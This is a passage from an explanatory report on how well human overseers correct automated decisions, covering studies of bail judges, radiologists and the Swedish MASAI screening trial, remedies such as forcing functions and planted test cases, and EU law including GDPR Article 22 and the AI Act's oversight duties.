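Whether human corrections improve results also depends on what the corrected results are compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. To compare different tasks, the meta-analysis expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary from person to person.

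People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is more useful to an office that already has working software and wants to know whether adding a person will help.

The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, beating the people alone by 0.46, but they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

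In one of the experiments, an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks, and human involvement made the results worse on one task and better on the other. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which meant four more errors per hundred than the AI made alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which meant 17 fewer errors per hundred than the AI made alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but their data cannot establish it.

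They have since updated the work for generative AI, such as chatbots that produce text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draw on 420 papers, nearly all of them different from the earlier set, and find the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The second result also rests on just 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't measure how the AI did alone.

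These experiments are imperfect evidence about oversight. In nearly all of the earlier ones, a person received the AI's input and then made the decision herself, so they are weaker evidence about people on the loop. The experiments also measured average performance, so an overseer who did slightly worse on ordinary cases but prevented one disaster would look like a failure.

### Catching errors and improving results

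Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show how people can reject most of an AI's errors and still end up with worse results. They reanalysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. People's own judgements differed from the AI's in about a third of cases.

When the person had been right and the AI was wrong, people kept their answer 80 percent of the time. When the person had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. The first situation made up 13 percent of all cases and the second 21 percent. So in every 100 cases, people removed about 10 of the AI's errors (80 percent of 13) and added about 14 (66 percent of 21). These estimates are rough because the figures are averages across very different tasks.

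Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The second person rejected 47 percent of the AI's wrong answers, a far smaller share than people who received advice did. But the second person accepted 71 percent of its correct answers, and this arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. An organisation that compared the two only by how many AI errors people caught would have chosen the less accurate one.

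The study simulated this arrangement by combining answers that people had already given, so it does not show that the arrangement would work as well in a hospital. It would also need a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Green notes that Indiana's supreme court, like Wisconsin's in the Loomis case, accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over them. Researchers can study what such discretion achieves by looking at bail decisions, where judges have a narrower aim than in sentencing. In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the law directs bail judges to release most defendants before trial while limiting the risk that defendants will miss court or be arrested again.

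Judges' success is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges also differ in leniency, and a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court even if her predictions are excellent.

Angelova and colleagues accounted for differences in leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent whom the algorithm rated safest. They could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could see how that group tended to behave and extrapolate from it.

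One study examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. At the same release rates, their decisions led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better when overriding it than if they had chosen at random.

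The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The override rate in this real court therefore didn't show whether overrides improved decisions, just as it doesn't in the benefits office calculation.

The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who heard more might have overridden the algorithm more wisely. The comparison also depends on extrapolation, although the researchers got similar results when they changed the extrapolation method and the kinds of misconduct they counted.

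Judges elsewhere did better than their tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, the PSA, with 1,891 cases. Judges saw the PSA's recommendations in only some of the cases. They followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, but their error rates were not significantly different from those in cases they decided without them. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judges and been unnecessarily harsh in demanding cash bail.

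Green had studied the same question in the laboratory with Yiling Chen in 2019. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. This matches the meta-analyses. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk defendants differently depending on their race.

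Judges' overrides can have uneven effects too. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, a tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Their departures from it prevented some of that harm, but also some of the tool's benefits. An average error rate would not show either pattern.

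People may also follow a system for reasons other than believing it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. If so, a low override rate may reflect only the risk of being blamed for overriding.

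### Call workers and radiologists

The child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County whom Green mentioned decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each report. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova published a study of how the workers responded when a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

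This is better evidence of good judgement than a high override rate would be, because the workers overrode selectively. They had other information, such as what the caller had said. But the study compared the faulty scores with those the tool should have shown, so it cannot show whether the workers' decisions were better for the children. A fault that produces odd scores may also be easier to notice than the ordinary errors of a tool working as intended.

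In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had background information about the patient. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not raise the chance of a correct decision on average unless the radiologists also had the background information.

A doctor and an accurate AI may not do better together if both have learned from the same kind of image, since they may be less able to correct each other's mistakes. When the AI agrees with a radiologist who has looked at the same scan, that is weaker evidence than a second opinion based on something else. The radiologist can also learn things from a patient's medical history that neither she nor the AI could see in the scan.

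### What the useful overseers knew

In several of these cases, the people who helped had information the system lacked, which economists call private information. The dismissal letter on the caseworker's desk is an example if the software never received it.

Private information can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between facts outside the data that bear on the outcome and noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. A judge who reads a file and meets the defendant can be influenced by both. In one study they discuss, a model trained to copy judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, probably in part because it kept what was consistent in their judgement and left out the noise.

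Angelova and colleagues found a similar difference between strong and weak judges. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

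These explanations are tentative, because the sample had only 62 judges and only about six of them beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the strong ones reliably. Years of experience did not distinguish the strong judges from the rest, although the strong judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to pick them.

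The same applies to other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. In another study, doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat usually did so without measurable justification. But a third study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Expertise may therefore be a reason to allow departures, if somebody checks whether they help.

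A sensible rule for the caseworker would be to override the software only when she can name a relevant fact that it lacked. "His job ended on 31 May, and the software has no employment dates" would qualify, but "he sounded honest on the phone" would not. The rule would stop her from correcting some errors, such as cases the software misjudged despite having all the facts, but it would make her overrides much easier to check.

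### What happens as systems improve

If the caseworker still catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct decisions, she does more harm as the software gets better. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions.

| Errors by the software alone | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors left | Highest false-alarm rate at which she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
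| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 120 | 490 | 570 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 12 | 499 | 507 | 0.12% |

At these rates, the reviewer improves the results only if the software is wrong more than about 7.7 percent of the time. If the software's error rate falls below that level in the three years after an office introduces it, a reviewer who was a valuable check at the start can end up adding more errors than she fixes, even though she works as she always has.

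However, her rates would probably change. A caseworker who sees fewer errors is likely to override less often, which lowers her false-alarm rate, but complacency would also lower her hit rate. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Her private information also becomes less useful. If caseworkers keep clearing flags because a job ended in May, for example, the office can give the software the employment dates.

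Berger and colleagues' model leads to the same advice. When people are as accurate as an AI, they do best with no general leaning for or against its advice. As the AI becomes more accurate than they are, they do better by accepting more of its recommendations, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is much better, the best policy is close to never overriding it, which is why some human-factors specialists favour that rule for tools that clearly outperform people.

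In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together may require worse AI. Recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of gains among the more experienced recruiters. A benefits office should be careful with this idea, because worse software wrongly flags more honest people in the first place. Using it is justified only if the office and its software together make fewer errors than the better software would alone.

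A safer response is to choose which decisions the caseworker reviews. Suppose the software makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and half of them are among 500 claims with unusual features, such as several short jobs in one year. If she reviews only those 500, she corrects 60 errors and wrongly overrides 20 of the 400 correct decisions, so the total falls from 200 to 160. Her judgment is no better than before. The review helps because one in five of the decisions she sees is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall. This works only if the office can tell in advance where the errors are concentrated.

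A good system can also fail suddenly, as the tool in Allegheny County did. Suppose software that normally makes one error in 500 decisions develops a fault and gets 60 of 200 wrong in a week. A caseworker who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly reverses 5 percent of correct decisions would remove 36 errors that week and add seven. In an ordinary week, however, she would add about ten errors. The office could avoid this by letting her report suspicious decisions instead of reversing them. She would make about ten reports in an ordinary week and 43 in the faulty one. A manager who saw that jump could stop the software and have people decide the claims until engineers had repaired it.

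## What training, interfaces and staffing change

A caseworker who corrects 60 percent of the software's errors but wrongly reverses 5 percent of its correct decisions might do better with a different screen, better training or fewer claims. Her managers should check how each remedy affects both rates, because making her more doubtful of every decision raises both. If the software makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, 570 decisions are wrong after her review. If a remedy led her to correct 80 percent of the errors and changed nothing else, 530 would be wrong. If it also led her to reverse 10 percent of the correct decisions, 1,020 would be wrong.

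### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make the caseworker record her own judgement before she sees the software's score. If the two disagree, she has a reason to look again. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a quick judgement.

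*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions, but overlooked the main ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one version added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

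The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is an estimate that follows from the other two.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the AI was right, people using these designs seem to have done slightly worse, by about five points, than those who saw its suggestion at once. The two effects nearly cancelled out. These figures imply that a forcing design improves results only if the system is wrong more than about one time in five. If it were wrong one time in 50, the design would spoil about 13 correct decisions for every error it prevented. That ratio is only an illustration, because the five-point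 loss is a rough estimate that could be due to chance, and people might behave differently with a more reliable system.

Deciding first did not work significantly better than waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, so the benefit may come more from the pause than from committing to an answer.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion at once, but they did not significantly prefer either. Across the designs, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An office that asks staff which screen they like best could easily choose the one that leaves them most dependent on the software.

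The participants were paid online volunteers with little at stake. When the AI was wrong, the designs significantly improved performance on the full task, including the choice of a replacement, only for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

The benefits office would also have trouble hiding the software's advice. If caseworkers see only flagged claims, they know the software found each one suspicious. The office would have to mix in unflagged claims, which adds work but also lets staff see what ordinary claims look like.

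### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation is supposed to show the overseer where a system went wrong. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have seen that the main one was missing, but few people did. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is.

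*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes research on when explanations help people judge an AI's advice. Bansal and others found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A follow-up by Chen and others in 2023 traced this to the form of the explanation. Showing people how much each factor had counted did not help them tell good advice from bad, but giving them examples they could reason from did. Kim and others found in 2025 that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people became more discerning when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

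The caseworker in the benefits office can open a linked June tax record in seconds and check it, whereas the explanation "irregular income contributed 40 percent to this score" gives her nothing to check.

Lumbroso would go further and state, with every important decision, what would have reversed it. A flag might read, "No income reported for June. This flag does not apply if the job ended before June." The caseworker then knows what to ask the claimant and can test the condition, which could be wrong. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with his own software projects but does not compare it with ordinary explanations in an experiment, so its effect on error rates is unknown.

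Displaying confidence made no significant difference in the meal experiment beyond what the explanation did. A confidence figure can reveal errors only if the system is less sure when it is wrong, and often it isn't in the cases where an overseer is most useful. If the dismissal letter never reached the software, for example, the remaining records may look clear, and the software may report 95 percent confidence in a mistaken flag. The office can find out how far to trust the figures by checking how often past decisions made with 95 percent confidence were right.

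### Practice on known mistakes

General training about AI does not seem to protect people from a model's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which such advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. It also reports that training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent results, and that gaps in knowledge cause about as many diagnostic errors as biases do. This fits the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people caught most misread digits but few breaches of the rules. A caseworker who doesn't know that a tax refund is not income needs to learn that rule more than to be trained about automation bias.

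Some evidence supports training people with a system that makes mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its recommendations. Seeing these failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. This was a small laboratory experiment, so it is weak evidence of how a caseworker would behave a year after training.

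Staff should train on mistakes the software really makes. The office could collect these from successful objections and from thorough investigations of randomly chosen claims. If trainers invent errors instead, staff may learn to spot ones that never occur.

### Planted test cases

Airports continue this kind of practice during ordinary work. Software on the screening machine occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds to the image or misses it, the machine shows that the threat was artificial.

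Planted threats address the rarity of real ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Suppose the benefits software flags 300 claims a week and six of the flags are wrong. If the office adds 15 invented claims with wrong flags, one flag in 15 is wrong instead of one in 50. Reviewing the invented claims takes five hours a week, at twenty minutes each. After ten weeks, the office has 150 results. If staff caught 90 of the planted errors, they catch about 60 percent of errors of that kind, give or take 8 points. Managers could not get that figure from real claims, because they never hear of most of the errors that staff miss.

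People who expect more errors also report more errors that aren't there. The office therefore has to include claims it knows were flagged correctly, and count how many of those flags caseworkers reject. If caseworkers reject more of both the incorrect and the correct flags, the planted cases may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

Planted cases also test only what a person can find in the file. No one would answer the phone for an invented claimant, so a caseworker who phones every claimant would soon identify the fakes. A caseworker who never phones could still get a perfect score. The office would need a colleague to play the claimant, or would have to accept that the tests don't measure how well caseworkers make inquiries beyond the file.

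### Answering for accuracy

Another remedy is to tell overseers that they will have to account for their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A similar attempt with professional pilots made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable.

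What people are held accountable for probably matters more than how accountable they feel. If the office investigates only the claims that a caseworker cleared, she can avoid trouble by approving every flag. Albright found that bail judges seemed to expect less blame when they had followed the algorithm, which suggests that people respond to this kind of incentive. The office should draw equal samples from the flags she approved and those she rejected, and investigate both thoroughly. This takes investigators' time, but the same investigations provide the feedback and practice cases that the other remedies need.

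### Fewer cases

A proper review takes time, but extra time alone may change little. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that people don't spend longer on an error they haven't noticed.

A lower caseload is more likely to help if it gives staff time for a specific step they now skip. For example, a caseworker whose target rises from three minutes per claim to fifteen can phone the claimant and learn that he lost his job in May. Without his phone number, she may spend the extra time rereading a file that doesn't contain that information.

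An office that cannot afford five times as many caseworker hours has to choose which claims get the longer review.

### Handing over only the uncertain cases

The software itself can choose which cases a person reviews, deciding those it is confident about and passing on the rest. Designers call this deferral. The caseworker gets fewer claims, but a larger share of them are wrong, which gives her a reason to stay alert.

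Deferring uncertain cases to people works only as well as the software's estimate of its own reliability. A claimant whose dismissal letter is missing may never reach a caseworker, because nothing in his record looks uncertain. A change in the law could also suddenly make a whole class of decisions wrong, even though the software rates them as reliable.

The office can limit both dangers by investigating a random sample of the decisions that nobody reviewed. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be about 95 percent sure that fewer than 1 percent of such decisions are wrong. Among 9,000 decisions, that could still mean nearly 90 errors, so finding no errors in the sample supports confidence in the system as a whole but doesn't protect a particular claimant.

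### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides the best test of dividing work by risk, because it involves professionals, real patients and random allocation. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer.

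The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to the usual two readings or to AI-supported readings. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) shows where the cancers were among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

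| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The next table shows results for the whole trial. The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two come from the trial's latest report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

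| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| All women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that emerged after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. They also found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, an improvement that the forcing designs did not produce.

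The trial's main measure, in the fifth row, was the rate of cancers emerging later. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise this rate by more than 20 percent, and it did. The fall from 1.76 to 1.55 could be due to chance. The trial has not measured deaths, so nobody yet knows whether finding the extra cancers saves lives. Some of them might never have caused harm, although most were invasive.

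### What made the trial succeed

The trial compared two whole ways of working, so it cannot show which part made the difference. Hernström and colleagues think that showing radiologists the risk score introduced a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that one in 14 high-risk examinations contains a cancer looks harder and calls women back more readily. She can be more cautious about calling back a woman with a low score, who is very unlikely to have cancer. Without AI, she finds a cancer in about one examination in 200 and cannot adjust to each woman's risk score. If they are right, the score eased the problem of rare targets without adding fake ones.

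The software also marked suspicious spots on the image, and radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the image themselves. They had already seen the overall score, so this was only partly a case of deciding before seeing the software's output.

Radiologists were also free to disagree with the software, and often did. Of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 490 had scores in the highest-risk category. The instructions were to call all of them back except obvious false alarms. Radiologists called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Calling back all 490 would have raised total recalls by 35 percent, from 861 to 1,162. Radiologists may have missed cancers in some of the 301 women they cleared, but the almost unchanged number of false alarms in the whole trial suggests that this discretion was worth having.

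The radiologists were well placed to use the software. Only those with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. Further tests on the women they called back also showed them whether the findings they or the software had flagged were cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may explain why the gain in cancers found grew from 20 percent in the interim results to 29 percent in the final results.

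One part of the arrangement still looks like the job that Bainbridge considered impossible. A radiologist read each of the 30,464 low-risk examinations to find six cancers. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. They warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI once studies have shown it to be safe. The trial recruited women for 20 months, which may be too short to show this.

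### Whether others got the same result

Other studies have reproduced the reduction in workload more consistently than the increase in cancers detected. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies that used AI to sort examinations by risk, and found that cancer detection stayed about the same while recalls fell by 11 percent. In each study, the designers had set the threshold to preserve the screening programme's existing detection rate, so the result partly reflects their choice.

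The software's effect also depends on how people use it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested AI as an extra reader in a working programme. The programme found more cancers, but radiologists had 6 percent more work and called back 11.3 percent more women. In a simulation where AI sorted the examinations instead, the workload fell by 44 percent with one cancer missed, or by 37 percent with none missed.

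In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists did not see the AI's results while they read mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that trial raised the number of cancers found by only 4 percent. This difference from MASAI is consistent with the "beneficial bias" explanation, but the trials also used different software, and *Ten Years* advises against combining their results because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

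The largest study from ordinary practice is PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women in Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gain. Even so, it makes it less likely that MASAI's result depended on a few unusually good radiologists in southern Sweden.

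### Which decisions the remedies help

In screening, a biopsy soon shows whether a suspicion was right. Many automated decisions can't be checked so quickly, but an income mismatch in the benefits office can usually be settled with a phone call and an employer's letter. For decisions like these, the office can collect known mistakes, plant test cases, check the software's confidence figures and tell staff how they did. This could plausibly give caseworkers much more control than they have now.

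Suppose the software refers 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions to a caseworker, and these contain 120 of its 200 errors. Suppose also that she has training, time to phone claimants and a rule that she must name a fact the software lacked before reversing a decision, and that she then catches 70 percent of the errors and wrongly reverses 1 percent of the correct decisions. She removes 84 errors and adds about nine, which leaves 125 errors in total. At twenty minutes per claim, this takes a tenth of the time needed to review all 10,000. These rates are assumptions that the office would have to test. If she reversed 5 percent of the correct decisions, she would reduce the total by only about 40 errors.

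The remedies do less for predictions, because nobody can check a prediction when it is made. A court can't test whether a judge catches errors by inserting a forecast known to be wrong, since nobody yet knows whether the defendant will be arrested. Training can help a judge recognise a circumstance that the tool ignores, but a warning to be careful may only make her reject more forecasts, good and bad.

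Training, interfaces and staffing help least when people have only seconds to act. A driver whose automated car is about to hit a pedestrian has no time to make her own decision before seeing the system's, read an explanation or consult a colleague. Practice and a clear warning may help her react faster, but sorting cases by risk doesn't help if the dangerous one arrives without notice.

When software is nearly always right, reviewing more of its decisions may be a waste of effort even if there is plenty of time. In the example above, 80 of the 125 remaining errors are in the 9,000 claims that no caseworker opened. If a caseworker reviewed those too, and corrected and introduced errors at the same rates as before, she would correct 56 errors and introduce 89. The office would do better to investigate a random sample, fix the software when the sample reveals a pattern of errors, and make it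 easy for a claimant to reach someone who can look at his dismissal letter.

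## What the law asks of overseers, and whether they can do it

If software stops a claimant's payment in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, may give him a right to reach a person. That right depends on whether anyone had a real part in the decision. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, instead requires companies and public bodies to ensure that a person can oversee certain AI systems.

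### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit qualifies, and refusing a loan usually does too. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A benefits office would normally rely on a law, and that law has to contain suitable safeguards.

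The word "solely" creates the loophole that Wagner described, in which an organisation adds someone who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

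This test would catch an office whose staff see only a risk score or can't reject a flag. It is harder to apply to a caseworker who opens every file, reads it for three minutes and approves. She has the authority, she may be competent, and the data were on her screen, but the claimant cannot see how she worked. Under the guidelines, organisations should record how much human involvement there is when they assess the risks to people's data, but they write that record themselves.

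### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

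The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

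After this ruling, a bank can't rely on a clerk's signature to show that a decision was not automated if the score nearly always settles it. But the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. In the Dutch case, staff reduced or stopped most of the benefits that the model selected for checking, but a lawyer for the tax authorities could argue that the model only chose whom to check. It is also less clear how the ruling applies when the same office calculates and uses the score, because the claimant can then put all their questions to that office.

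The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A benefits claimant given such an explanation might discover that the software never received his dismissal letter.

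The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but does not change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate bill on data law that would rewrite Article 22. Under that proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The existing wording applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt that change.

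### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which excludes some ADM systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system has to infer how to produce its outputs. A program that compares two income figures by fixed rules, much as Robodebt's did, may therefore fall outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

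The high-risk class includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw public benefits. It also includes AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Cars have their own safety legislation, so the oversight duties do not apply to them directly. The 2026 amendments treat machinery similarly, but require the Commission to add matching safety requirements to the machinery rules.

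An organisation can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person. Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the Commission's draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which it works. The quoted wording applies even to a person who can overturn the output, so it is broader than the rule Bauer (2026) describes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, which covers only a person who cannot. The draft's approach is a sensible answer to quasi-automation, because appointing someone to sign won't change a system's classification.

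The Commission presented the guidance on 19 May 2026, and Bauer was still citing it as a draft in September. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports no formal timetable for adoption, but the software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidance is not binding, and even a final version would leave the binding interpretation to the Court of Justice.

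The high-risk duties have not started. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duty, so the lack of standards leaves companies unsure what compliance requires. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the only harmonised standard published so far covers quality management. The standard on human oversight is still in development.

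Many older systems will be exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits office that installs its software in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the oversight duties, and a bank might never have to meet them. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so another bank could install the same unchanged credit software in 2029 and still be exempt. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

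### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets out the oversight duties, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change. The provider, the company that develops the system, must deliver it so that overseers can do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column apply these to the benefits office.

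| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
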